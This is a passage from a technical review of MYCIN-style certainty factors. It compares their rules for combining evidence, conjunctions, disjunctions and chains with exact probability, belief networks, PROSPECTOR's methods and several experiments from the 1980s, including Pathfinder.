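Before any reports, the probability of the claim is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Half of this comes from cases in which the claim is true, so the probability of the deaths is 0.5 if the person made the claim. If not, it is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. One report raises the probability of the claim to 0.81, and the probability of the deaths becomes

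0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 0.06 = 0.42

Further reports can only make the listener surer that the person made the claim, so they cannot push the probability of the deaths above 0.5. Taken alone, each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.65. The parallel rule multiplies the odds by that ratio again for each new report.

| Reports | Belief network | Parallel rule |
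|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |

The network can also include uncertainty about whether the outlets share a source. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that all three rely on one interview, and otherwise expects each to have its own, equally reliable informant. After three reports, the probability of the deaths is 0.81. When the listener learns that all three relied on one interview, it falls to 0.50, as in Henrion's story. This drop follows from the same probabilities, without any special rule for the discovery.

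Belief networks handle explaining away similarly. Heckerman gives a full set of probabilities for Mr. Holmes, including a prior of 1 in 10,000 for a burglary. With these, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary to 0.16%, and the newscast lowers it to 0.06%. For the calls alone, the rules' certainty factor of 0.94 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 17, close to the network's 16. After the newscast, the ratio rises to about 83 under the rules but falls to 5.9 in the network.

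### What the network costs

The network requires more judgments from the expert than the rules do. The news example with a shared source requires nine probabilities, compared with three certainty factors and a prior for the separate rules. Mr. Holmes's network requires 12 probabilities, compared with five certainty factors. Both networks are still far smaller than a full joint distribution, which would require 31 probabilities for the news and 63 for Mr. Holmes.

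The number of probabilities needed at a single node can still grow exponentially with its number of causes. The alarm has two possible causes and needs four probabilities, one for each combination. A symptom with ten possible causes would need 1,024. Heckerman and Horvitz call this a potential disadvantage, but cite a method by Jin Kim and Judea Pearl that often calculates the combinations from simpler probabilities. For instance, a burglary alone fails to trigger Mr. Holmes's alarm 5% of the time, and an earthquake alone fails 80% of the time. If both occur and act independently, both fail 4% of the time, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.96, the same figure as in Heckerman's network.

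The additional judgments may also be easier to make. Heckerman cites psychological research in which people were more comfortable judging how likely an effect is given its cause than the reverse. Physicians, for example, prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, but certainty factors require them to judge how strongly the symptom suggests the disease.

The network also keeps some of the convenience of rules. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine that Mr. Holmes realises it is April Fools' Day and remembers the prank he played on his neighbour a year earlier. He has to add a node for the date, draw an arrow from it to the phone call and reassess the probabilities of a call. The rest of the network stays the same.

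Computation was a more serious obstacle in the 1980s. Kim and Pearl's original algorithm worked only if at most one path connected any two propositions. Pearl had proposed ways around this, but Henrion notes that a complete treatment of dependence requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of sources. He thought random simulation was promising because its computation grows only in proportion to the size of the network, though its accuracy depends on the number of samples. Heckerman and Horvitz reply that a network usually requires no more computation than rules that express the same dependencies. That is a fair answer to anyone who would otherwise write a rule for every combination, but MYCIN's builders had kept computation low by leaving the dependencies out.

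### Bayesian calculations that assume independence

Bayes' theorem alone does not prevent double counting. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of three reports from one interview gives a probability of 0.85, the same as the parallel rule gives. Henrion includes PROSPECTOR, and even the Bayesian networks of the time, among the methods that assumed conditional independence when combining evidence from different rules.

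*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) examines the same problem in subjective logic, a later method for combining uncertain opinions about whom to trust. If two opinions arrive through the same intermediary, discounting each for the intermediary's unreliability and then combining them counts the intermediary twice. The right order is to combine the opinions first and discount the result once. In certainty-factor arithmetic, two opinions of 0.8 through an intermediary with a reliability of 0.5 give 0.64 if they are discounted first and 0.48 if they are combined first. Some networks of trust cannot be rearranged to allow this, and the usual solution is to remove some of the links, which discards evidence.

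Unlike MYCIN's rules, probability theory can use the missing information directly. In the example with 1,000 patients, a statistician who learns that the findings overlap can replace the second likelihood ratio of 4 with 1.5 and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. MYCIN had no such number to change, so someone would have had to rewrite its rules for each combination of findings.

Modellers sometimes leave out dependence even when they could represent it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) presents a Bayesian model that assesses evidence for consciousness in AI systems and treats the indicators as conditionally independent. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since many indicators reflect capabilities with a common origin, and that the model may overestimate the evidence as a result. Related indicators affect the conclusion only through shared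 intermediate features, which limits the double counting much as the interview limits the effect of the news reports. The modellers left out the remaining correlations because the probabilities would have been much harder to specify and the extra parameters would have increased the risk of overfitting.

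## Compound conditions and chains of rules

Before MYCIN combines a rule's contribution with those of other rules, it takes the minimum or maximum of the certainty factors of the rule's conditions and multiplies the result by the rule's certainty factor. Under the 1975 definition, the minimum and maximum are sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak. The multiplication is exact under one reasonable assumption, provided the evidence supports the rule's condition.

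### The minimum for "and"

Suppose A and B each have a prior of 0.5 and are independent both before and after the evidence. The prior probability that both are true is then 0.25. A certainty factor of 0.8 raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9, so if A and B both have that factor, the probability of "A and B" rises to 0.81. That is a rise of 0.56 out of a possible 0.75, so the correct factor for "A and B" is 0.747, while MYCIN's rule of taking the minimum gives 0.8.

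| Factors for A and B | Probabilities of A and B | Probability of both | Correct factor | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.747 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.387 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 and -0.2 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.147 | -0.2 |
| 0.8 and -0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | -0.64 | -0.8 |
| -0.8 and -0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | -0.96 | -0.8 |

The errors arise because the minimum uses only one of the two factors. When both conditions have a factor of 0.8, each is still slightly doubtful, but the minimum includes only one of the two doubts. When the factors are 0.8 and 0.2, the minimum leaves out the strong support for A and is too low. With two supported conditions and these priors, the minimum overstates the evidence when the factors are close together and understates it when they are far apart.

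In the third row, the minimum even indicates a fall, although the probability that both conditions hold has risen from 0.25 to 0.36.

The errors in the last two rows did not affect MYCIN's conclusions, because a rule contributed nothing unless its condition had a factor above 0.2. The errors in the second and third rows matter more, because the threshold would block a rule that should have contributed something.

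Adding conditions makes the overstatement worse. If a rule has five independent conditions, each with a prior of 0.5 and a factor of 0.8, the correct factor for all five together is 0.58. With ten such conditions it is 0.35, but taking the minimum gives 0.8 in both cases.

Whether MYCIN overstates or understates the evidence also depends on the priors. In an example from Heckerman, a patient's grimace supports chest pain with a factor of 0.7, and clutching the throat supports shortness of breath with a factor of 0.9. Under a third rule, the two symptoms together support a heart attack with a factor of 0.9, so MYCIN's arithmetic gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the symptoms are independent and each has a prior of 0.5, this is too low, because the combined condition should have a factor of 0.74 and the rule should contribute 0.67. If each has a prior of 0.1, 0.63 is too high, because the rule should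 contribute only 0.59.

### The maximum for "or"

With the same two propositions, the prior probability that at least one is true is 0.75. The results mirror those for "and".

| Factors for A and B | Probability of at least one | Correct factor | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and -0.8 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| -0.8 and -0.8 | 0.19 | -0.747 | -0.8 |

Taking the maximum understates the evidence for "A or B" when both inputs are positive, since a second likely alternative should make "A or B" more probable. It overstates the evidence when the evidence counts against B, because it leaves out B's negative value.

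If evidence supports two independent conditions, A with factor x and B with factor y, the correct factor for "A or B" is x + y - xy, whatever the priors. This is MYCIN's parallel formula. "A or B" is false only if both are false. The evidence multiplies the probability that A is false by 1 - x and the probability that B is false by 1 - y, so it multiplies the probability that both are false by (1 - x)(1 - y), which equals 1 - (x + y - xy).

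Lucas (2001), in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, argues that noisy-OR and noisy-AND, two models widely used in belief networks, look like reinventions of certainty-factor combination functions. The calculation for Mr. Holmes's alarm, which multiplied the failure rates of its two causes, was a noisy-OR.

Adams tested the minimum and maximum on mutually exclusive hypotheses. The conjunction of two such hypotheses has zero probability regardless of the evidence, but the minimum can still give it a positive certainty factor. An expert would be unlikely to write a rule that required two incompatible conditions, but the corresponding error for "or" is more likely to occur.

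Suppose a stain suggests that an organism is either a staphylococcus or a streptococcus without distinguishing between them. The probability of each rises from 0.1 to 0.46, which gives each a certainty factor of 0.4. The probability that it is one or the other rises from 0.2 to 0.92, so the correct factor for the disjunction is 0.9. Taking the maximum of the two individual factors gives only 0.4, so a rule that applies equally to both organisms would contribute less than half of what it should.

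### Conditions that go together

Independence is often a poor assumption for the conditions of a single rule. Chest pain and shortness of breath, for instance, tend to occur together because a heart attack causes both. *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise and Henrion, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, gives the range of possible probabilities that two conditions both hold. If A and B each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of both lies between 0.8 and 0.9. If each has a probability of 0.6, it lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

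The upper end of each range is the minimum of the two probabilities. The minimum is correct when the propositions are as strongly correlated as possible, so that the less probable one is true only when the other is. Under the same assumption, the probability of "or" is the maximum of the two, which is the lowest it can be. Wise and Henrion conclude that MYCIN in effect assumes maximum correlation, although they add that this depends on the priors.

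The priors matter a great deal, as van der Gaag shows with an argument about nested propositions. Every streptococcus is a gram-positive coccus, so "gram-positive coccus and streptococcus" means the same as "streptococcus". Suppose the evidence raises the probability of a streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.55, which is a certainty factor of 0.5, and that of a gram-positive coccus from 0.5 to 0.6, which is a factor of 0.2. The conjunction should have a factor of 0.5, but the minimum gives 0.2, and MYCIN would treat the condition as false. Taking the minimum of the probabilities would correctly give 0.55, but this fails for the factors because they measure changes from different priors.

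Van der Gaag doubts that any natural set of assumptions would justify the minimum and maximum under the 1975 definition. Adams thought these operations mattered little in practice, but she points out that every rule with more than one condition uses them. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* argues that the operations violate the conditional independence that parallel combination requires, and recommends avoiding them.

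Some experimental evidence comes from PROSPECTOR, a mineral-exploration system that applied the minimum and maximum to probabilities instead of certainty factors. It could also treat each piece of evidence separately and multiply the likelihood ratios. In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, another 1980s paper, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013) compared the three methods on small computer-generated networks with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. They judged accuracy against minimum cross-entropy updating, which changes a probability distribution as little as possible to fit new probabilities.

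Multiplying the ratios was the most accurate method in 61 of 66 networks with independent evidence and in 58 of 73 with associated evidence. Taking the minimum did well only when the conclusion was about equally probable in every case where at least one piece of evidence was false. An expert would choose to write "and" in roughly this situation, because having one condition without the other is no better than having neither. Randomly generated networks seldom have this property, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using "and" indiscriminately than against well-chosen rules.

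### Multiplication along a chain

In a chain, the evidence *e* bears on an intermediate hypothesis *i*, which bears on the final hypothesis *h*. Suppose *e* affects *h* only through *i*, so that anyone who knew whether *i* was true would learn nothing more about *h* from *e*. Then, as van der Gaag, in *Different Notions of Uncertainty in Quasi-Probabilistic Models*, derives,

P(h | e) = P(h | i) × P(i | e) + P(h | not-i) × P(not-i | e)

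The prior P(h) has the same form, with P(i) and P(not-i) in place of the updated probabilities. Subtracting it gives

P(h | e) - P(h) = (P(h | i) - P(h | not-i)) × (P(i | e) - P(i))

If *i* were certain, the last bracket would be 1 - P(i). The actual rise in *h* is therefore a fraction (P(i | e) - P(i)) / (1 - P(i)) of the rise that certainty about *i* would bring. When *e* supports *i*, this fraction is the 1975 certainty factor for *i*. Dividing both rises by 1 - P(h) turns them into factors as well:

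CF(h, e) = CF(h, i) × CF(i, e)

So MYCIN's multiplication is exact in this case. The same argument works for a rule that counts against *h*, with P(h) as the divisor.

For example, let P(i) = 0.5, P(i | e) = 0.9, P(h | i) = 0.8 and P(h | not-i) = 0.2. The prior of *h* is 0.5. Under probability, P(h | e) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The certainty factors are 0.8 for *i* and 0.6 for the rule from *i* to *h*, and their product, 0.48, also raises *h* from 0.5 to 0.74.

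Van der Gaag proves that the multiplication rule is exact for nested groups, where everyone with *h* has *i* and everyone with *i* has *e*. Adams had rejected this case and claimed that the rule did not hold under "any other natural set" of assumptions. To check the result, suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have *e*, 200 of those have *i*, and 100 of those have *h*. The certainty factor for *i* given *e* is 0.25 and the factor for *h* given *i* is 0.444, so their product is 0.111. Learning *e* raises the probability of *h* from 0.1 to 0.2. This increase of 0.1, divided by the maximum possible increase of 0.9, is also 0.111.

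Nested groups are a special case of the condition that *e* affects *h* only through *i*, and the broader condition is far more plausible in medicine. Adams was therefore too pessimistic about supporting evidence, though his objection still holds for evidence against *i*.

Van der Gaag's result applies to a single step with correct inputs, but the multiplication passes on any earlier error. In the earlier example with two findings and a prior of 0.2, the parallel rule gave 0.69 instead of 0.80. If that hypothesis is *i*, and P(h | i) and P(h | not-i) are again 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of *h* comes out as 0.61 instead of 0.68.

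The multiplication fails when *e* affects belief in *h* other than through the intermediate conclusion, as the earthquake did in the burglar alarm example. Heckerman, following Judea Pearl, traces such failures to chains that reason from a cause to its effect and then from that effect to a different cause.

### Chains of likelihood ratios

If certainty factors are rescaled likelihood ratios, the parallel rule is exact, but multiplying factors along a chain is no longer exact. In the example that gave 0.74, the evidence for *i* has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is a factor of 0.889 on MYCIN's scale, and the rule has a ratio of 4, or a factor of 0.75. The product of the two factors raises *h* to 0.75, close enough to 0.74 for any practical purpose.

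The result is much worse when *i* is rare. Let P(i) be 0.01 and keep P(h | i) and P(h | not-i) at 0.8 and 0.2, which gives *h* a prior probability of 0.206. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of *i* only to 0.09, so the probability of *h* should rise to 0.26. But the factors are 0.9 for the evidence and 0.935 for the rule, and their product raises it to 0.62. This is too high because the factor of 0.9 is used as if *i* were nearly established, when *i* is still improbable. Under the 1975 definition, the factor for *i* would have been only 0.083, and the chain would have given the correct 0.26.

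Heckerman says the functions for chains, "and", and "or" closely approximate probability under the likelihood-ratio reading. The approximation is close for the first chain but not the second. His earlier paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, is more critical. It explains that a very unlikely intermediate hypothesis needs strong evidence before it noticeably affects the conclusion.

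The change of definition also affects MYCIN's rule of taking the minimum certainty factor when conditions are joined by "and". If two independent conditions each rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability that both hold is 0.81. The minimum gives 0.85 under the 1975 definition, which overstates the evidence, and 0.75 under the likelihood-ratio definition, which understates it. Neither definition makes all of MYCIN's operations agree with probability.

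### Evidence against the intermediate hypothesis

If the evidence lowers P(i) from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first chain, the probability of *h* should fall to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. MYCIN leaves it at 0.5 because a rule contributes nothing when its condition has a negative factor.

*Probabilistic Interpretations* describes this as an implicit assumption that "not *i*" has a factor of 0 for every hypothesis. That assumption contradicts the rule, because the prior of *h* is a weighted average of P(h | i) and P(h | not-i). If *i* raises the probability of *h*, "not *i*" must lower it.

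The size of the omission depends on how common *i* is. If P(i) is 0.01, the prior probability of *h* is 0.206, and ruling out *i* would lower it only to 0.2. If P(i) is 0.9, the prior is 0.74, and ruling out *i* should lower it to 0.2. The omission was therefore mostly harmless for rare organisms but could badly understate evidence against a common condition.

In the paper's example, liking solo backpacking counts against being an extrovert with a factor of -0.5, and being an extrovert supports doing social work with a factor of 0.4. MYCIN draws no conclusion about social work from the backpacking. If not being an extrovert has a factor of -0.4 for social work, the correct result on Heckerman's preferred scale is -0.2.

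PROSPECTOR avoided the problem by having the expert give each rule two likelihood ratios, one for when the condition was true and one for when it was false. In the first chain, these are 4 and 1/4, which turn a prior of 0.5 for *h* into 0.8 and 0.2. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) presented the method in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* as a way to combine formal probability with experts' subjective judgments.

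When the condition was uncertain, PROSPECTOR interpolated between these results. If *e* supported *i*, it calculated

P(h | e) = P(h) + (P(h | i) - P(h)) × (P(i | e) - P(i)) / (1 - P(i))

The final fraction is the 1975 certainty factor for *i*, so this is the same calculation as MYCIN's multiplication. If *e* counted against *i*, PROSPECTOR used the second number:

P(h | e) = P(h) - (P(h) - P(h | not-i)) × (P(i) - P(i | e)) / P(i)

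When P(i) falls to 0.1, this gives 0.5 - 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.26, as it should.

A MYCIN expert could get the same result by writing a second rule for "not *i*", with a factor of -0.6. Van der Gaag notes that one PROSPECTOR rule is similar to such a pair of MYCIN rules.

PROSPECTOR's method also needed priors for *i* and *h*, and experts' numbers often contradicted one another. Suppose an expert gives 0.8 for P(h | i), 0.2 for P(h | not-i), 0.5 for P(h), and 0.3 for P(i). The first three numbers imply that P(i) is 0.5. If evidence raises the probability of *i* from 0.3 to 0.4, the ordinary probability formula gives 0.44 for *h*, which is below its prior of 0.5 even though the evidence favours *i* and *i* supports *h*.

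Correcting the prior was impractical because the same hypothesis could appear in many rules. PROSPECTOR instead uses two formulas that give the same result at the expert's own priors, so *h* stays at 0.5 when *i* stays at 0.3. Raising *i* to 0.4 raises *h* to 0.54, which is the intended direction. *Probabilistic Interpretations* still calls the method non-Bayesian, because no consistent set of probabilities fits the expert's four numbers.

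## Experiments comparing certainty factors with probability

Between 1975 and 1993, several researchers gave the same inputs to certainty factors and to a probabilistic method and compared the answers. Some found that certainty factors overstate evidence, while others found that they understate it. The result depends largely on which operation the experimenters tested and which answer they treated as correct.

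### The 1975 comparison

Shortliffe and Buchanan made the first comparison in the paper that introduced certainty factors, testing MYCIN's method for combining evidence from different rules against a probabilistic model. Henrion describes a pronounced tendency for certainty factors to respond too weakly to evidence. When the combined evidence was strong, the certainty factor was on average about half what it should have been. In a quarter of the cases, supporting evidence lowered the factor or contrary evidence raised it.

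Ben Wise, who had worked with Henrion, later fitted a straight line to the same data. *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 2013), written in 1986, reports that MYCIN's response was about 51% of the correct amount. The line explained 74% of the variance, so the 51% figure summarizes the trend fairly well but doesn't reliably predict individual cases.

Both figures apply to the original formula, CF = MB - MD. Van Melle's revision gives larger values for mixed evidence, so the shortfall of about half may not apply to EMYCIN and later systems. But the revision could not have corrected any case that went in the wrong direction, because it divides MB - MD by a positive number, which never changes its sign.

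Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote in 1984 that they would need more experiments to find out how widely the model applied. Henrion complained that developers were by then using certainty factors in many other fields, apparently without any such experiments.

### Minimum cross-entropy as a standard

Later experimenters wanted to test whole sets of rules with uncertain inputs. Bayes' theorem applies when someone observes that a proposition is true, but a physician who enters 8 out of 10 for "grows in chains" has only become more confident that it is true. The theorem therefore does not directly give the correct answer for such inputs.

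Jeffrey's rule is the usual way to handle one uncertain proposition. It averages the conclusion's probability if the proposition is true and its probability if the proposition is false, weighted by the new probability of each case. The earlier calculation for a chain of rules used the same method.

With two uncertain propositions, applying Jeffrey's rule to the second usually disturbs the probability just set for the first. One can go back and forth between them until both probabilities stay where they should be. The result is the minimum cross-entropy solution. Of all the distributions that agree with the new probabilities, it is the one that departs least from the old distribution, as measured by the cross-entropy

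sum of q × log(q / p)

where *p* is the old probability of each combination of propositions, *q* is the new one, and the sum runs over all the combinations.

The method also needs a complete starting distribution, which a set of rules does not provide. A distribution over eighteen true-or-false propositions requires 262,143 independent probabilities, and an expert might supply a dozen. Wise and Henrion filled in the rest by choosing the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least information beyond what the expert provided.

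The distribution was completed from the rules before the facts of a case were entered, and an example shows why the order matters. Suppose one rule gives a 40% chance of pregnancy to a patient with a swollen belly and morning sickness, and another gives no chance to a male patient. If a patient with both symptoms is male, updating the completed distribution gives a probability of zero. Requiring a single distribution to satisfy both the rules and the patient's data would either be impossible or leave the man with a 40% chance of being pregnant.

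The main argument for this standard is a 1980 proof by John Shore and Rodney Johnson that any updating method with a few basic consistency properties must give the same answers as minimum cross-entropy. One of these properties is that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same answer.

Minimum cross-entropy gives the same result as ordinary Bayesian updating when the evidence is certain, but the two can differ when it is uncertain. If a user enters 0.9 for a proposition, minimum cross-entropy treats 0.9 as the proposition's final probability, after all the evidence. A Bayesian could instead treat the user's report as one piece of evidence and let other findings push the probability above 0.9. The benchmark also depends on how the maximum-entropy step filled in the missing probabilities, so a method that disagrees with it may still be right about real patients or machines.

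### The reactor-accident rules

Wise and Henrion used this standard in 1985 to test several methods on a set of rules for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents. They converted certainty factors to probabilities in a way equivalent to the 1975 definition. They also took the priors for MYCIN's arithmetic from the maximum-entropy distribution, so both methods started with the same priors.

The rule set had nine rules and 18 propositions: ten alarms and symptoms, four intermediate conclusions and four types of accident. Wise and Henrion chose rule strengths between 70% and 95%, and added that the probability of no accident was 1% and the probability of exactly one accident was 95%. For each type of accident, they ran one test in which the alarms and symptoms that supported it had a probability of 95% and all the others 5%.

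Certainty factors gave probabilities that were too extreme, both for and against the conclusions. Fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague terms such as "tall", made the same error to a greater degree. In the one test for which Wise and Henrion print figures, the mean absolute error on the intermediate conclusions was 0.237 for certainty factors, 0.357 for fuzzy logic, and 0.077 for a simple probabilistic method that assumed independence. On a scale where 0 is as good as random guessing and 1 is perfect, certainty factors scored 0.09.

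The ranking changed for the accidents themselves. The independence method had a mean absolute error of 0.344, while certainty factors had a mean squared error of 0.044, so their mean absolute error was at most 0.21. Wise and Henrion had expected errors to grow along the chain of rules and were surprised that certainty factors did better on the final conclusions than on the intermediate ones.

This experiment is a main source for the claim that certainty factors overstate evidence. It consists of four tests of one rule set, and Wise and Henrion call the results primarily illustrative. Their printed error measures ignore direction, so they do not show how much of the error was overstatement. The two added statements may have contributed to any overstatement because they make the four accidents nearly mutually exclusive. Strong evidence for one accident should therefore lower the probability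 of the others, but ordinary certainty-factor rules do not make this adjustment.

In the same paper, Wise and Henrion also report evidence of understatement. For a single rule with an uncertain condition, MYCIN was among the methods that gave the conclusion the lowest probability. That comparison has its own weakness, because the result depends on how likely the conclusion is when the condition is false. MYCIN left the conclusion at its prior in that case, while the independence method assumed a probability of 0.5.

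### Testing the operations separately

In his 1986 paper, Wise tested MYCIN's operations one at a time. For "and", he gave two propositions a prior of 0.5 each and varied how often they occurred together. The probability that both were true was 0.111 when they were negatively correlated and 0.389 when they were positively correlated, compared with 0.25 if they had been independent.

| Factors for A and B | MYCIN's minimum | Correct factor, negative correlation | Correct factor, positive correlation |
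|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.776 | 0.746 |
| 0.8 and -0.8 | -0.8 | -0.501 | -0.746 |
| -0.8 and -0.8 | -0.8 | -0.991 | -0.885 |

Wise concludes that the minimum overstates the evidence if at least one factor is positive and understates it if both are negative, whatever the correlation. This conclusion is too general, because the factors in his table are all the same size. The earlier example with factors of 0.8 and 0.2 showed that the minimum can understate the evidence when both factors are positive but far apart.

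He also describes a case in which the minimum fails badly. One of a rule's conditions was almost certain from the start and has received no new evidence, so its certainty factor is 0. The others were very unlikely, but the evidence has now proved them, so their factors are 1. All the conditions together are now almost certainly true, but the minimum of the factors is 0, which wrongly implies that their joint probability has not changed from a prior close to zero.

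For "or", taking the maximum understated the evidence when both factors were positive and overstated it otherwise. Wise then compared the parallel rule, which merges the results of separate rules, with the correct factor for "A or B". The table below gives his results for two independent propositions with priors of 0.5. The last column adds a calculation for two factors that come from conditionally independent findings about a single hypothesis with a prior of 0.5.

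| Factors | Parallel rule | Correct for "A or B" | Correct for one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.976 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.690 |
| 0.8 and -0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| -0.8 and -0.8 | -0.96 | -0.747 | -0.976 |

These figures do not support Wise's claim that merging rules is the only operation that consistently overstates evidence. Even by his own standard, the parallel rule is exact in two rows, too weak in one and too strong only in the last.

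The larger problem is that "A or B" is the wrong standard, because it gives the probability that at least one of two different propositions is true. MYCIN merged rules that bore on the same hypothesis, for example when two findings both suggested a streptococcus, so the correct answer is the posterior probability of that hypothesis. Compared with the last column, the parallel rule is exact when the findings cancel and slightly too weak in the other three rows.

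Wise believed that merging overstated the evidence, so he suggested that "and", "or" and chaining must have understated it by even more to produce the 1975 shortfall. He advised anyone who wanted to improve MYCIN to work on those operations and leave merging alone. But according to Henrion, the 1975 comparison tested merging, the method for combining evidence from different rules. If so, "and" and "or" cannot explain the shortfall. Merging tends to understate agreeing evidence, which can explain at least some of the shortfall, and the original subtraction formula probably made it worse.

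### Thirty-six small rule sets

Wise also ran 36 small examples with one to twelve rules each. He varied the chain length, the number of conditions per rule, the rule strength, and whether rules shared a condition. He set the probability of each input to about 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 or 0.95 and tried every combination. A method scored 1 for matching minimum cross-entropy exactly, 0 for doing as well as random guessing and -1 for the worst possible answers.

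He compared six methods, including two versions of MYCIN. In his "two-sided" version, evidence against a rule's condition also counted against its conclusion, whereas in the real MYCIN the rule had no effect in that case. The lowest scores for the three best methods are given below, each an average over all trials of one example.

| Method | Lowest score |
|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 0.643 |
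| MYCIN | 0.517 |
| Two-sided MYCIN | 0.011 |

MYCIN's best score was 0.998, and Wise judged all three methods usually accurate. The other three did no better than random guessing on at least some examples. Wise considered conditional independence the most robust method and attributed this to its having more parameters.

MYCIN got its lowest score on an example in which several rules bore on one conclusion and their conditions were conditionally independent. Two-sided MYCIN got its best score, 0.997, on the same example. Both versions merged rules in the same way, so merging cannot have caused MYCIN's low score, which came from ignoring evidence against a rule's condition. The example also shows that the parallel rule works almost perfectly when conditional independence holds.

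Correcting this fault made MYCIN worse in other cases. Two-sided MYCIN scored 0.011 on a rule with three positively correlated conditions. Taking the minimum discards all but one condition, so with mixed evidence the two-sided version often moved too far from the prior or in the wrong direction. The real MYCIN stayed at the prior, which was usually closer to the right answer. Wise calls these cancelling errors. The scores use squared error, so they cannot show whether a method overstated or understated the evidence overall.

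### Certainty factors after tuning

These experiments used certainty factors calculated from their formal definition. People who build expert systems rarely calculate them this way. Instead, they choose a number, run some cases and adjust it until the program behaves well. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013) therefore asked how accurate each method could be with the best possible numbers in their 1987 study, *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*.

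The study used 109 computer-generated networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, like those Yadrick and colleagues had used to test PROSPECTOR. Each piece of evidence was tested at five probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which made 25 cases per network. A search program adjusted each method's parameters to bring its answers as close as possible to those given by minimum cross-entropy.

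| Method | Average error | Largest error for any network |
|---|---|---|
| Independence model | 0.006 | 0.036 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| MYCIN | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| Linear equation | 0.048 | 0.152 |

The errors are root mean squares on the probability scale, so a well-tuned MYCIN was typically off by about five percentage points. This is a modest error, but a simple linear equation did just as well:

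P(conclusion) = a + b × P(first evidence) + c × P(second evidence)

Wise and colleagues included this equation as a baseline and expected it to be the least accurate of the four methods. MYCIN had five adjustable numbers and the equation had three, but both methods did well on the same networks and badly on the same networks, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96.

All three less accurate methods work best when the effects of the two pieces of evidence add. For example, suppose a fault has a probability of 0.1 with neither warning sign and 0.2 with either one alone. If the effects add, the probability with both signs is 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.3. If the actual probability is 0.9, because each sign is weak evidence without the other, the gap is 0.6. Wise and colleagues found that MYCIN's error was about 0.122 times this gap plus 0.001, or about 0.07 here.

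The independence model avoids the problem because it has a separate probability for each of the four combinations of the two pieces of evidence. It therefore differs from "idiot Bayes", which multiplies separate likelihood ratios. The independence model assumes only that the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other when it averages over uncertain inputs.

None of the versions tested in the study included MYCIN's "and" rules, which an expert would use for signs known to matter only in combination. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that such rules might have improved MYCIN's accuracy but would have required estimating more numbers. They did not record the direction of the errors, and tuning would in any case have removed any consistent bias that changing the parameters could correct.

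### Inference methods in Pathfinder

Experiments on small artificial networks had not settled whether the choice of method mattered in a large system. Heckerman tested this in 1988 with Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. It covered 51 diseases, more than 100 features visible under a microscope and over 30 other findings.

The project began with a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, another way of representing degrees of belief. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman (2013) recalls that the team later switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling the expert who was testing it. After a few cases, the expert asked what they had done and called the program fantastic.

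The formal experiment compared three methods that used the same probabilities from the same expert:

- Simple Bayes assumed that the findings were conditionally independent given each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method multiplied likelihood ratios for each disease separately. This is equivalent to MYCIN's parallel rule when certainty factors are rescaled likelihood ratios.
- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method used MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence, but entered the posterior probability of the disease given each finding as the factor.

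The last method therefore uses a posterior where the formula requires an increment, which is the mistake described earlier. Heckerman presents it as a warning of how a confusing literature can mislead novices.

Heckerman compared each method with the expert's own probabilities for the diseases. The expert gave these after looking at the same list of observations as the program, and again after seeing the results of all three methods. Heckerman measured how serious each method's errors were as well as how large, since missing Hodgkin's disease is far worse than mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease. Heckerman (2019) reports in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that simple Bayes was the most accurate method.

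The result shows that the method can matter in a real system, but it provides little evidence about overstatement. The odds-likelihood probabilities did not add up to 1, so Heckerman rescaled them, and rescaling can hide an overstatement. In the earlier example with three equally common organisms, the parallel rule gave organism A a probability of 0.56 when the correct figure was 0.48. Rescaling reduces the 0.56 to 0.49. MYCIN also rescaled the factors of mutually exclusive hypotheses, though not in quite the same way.

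Heckerman warns against applying the result to other fields. The standard was also one expert's judgment, and the same expert had supplied the probabilities for all three methods. He had found likelihood ratios much harder to estimate than the probability of a finding given a disease, so Heckerman calculated the ratios for him, help that a MYCIN expert would not have had.

### When people choose the numbers

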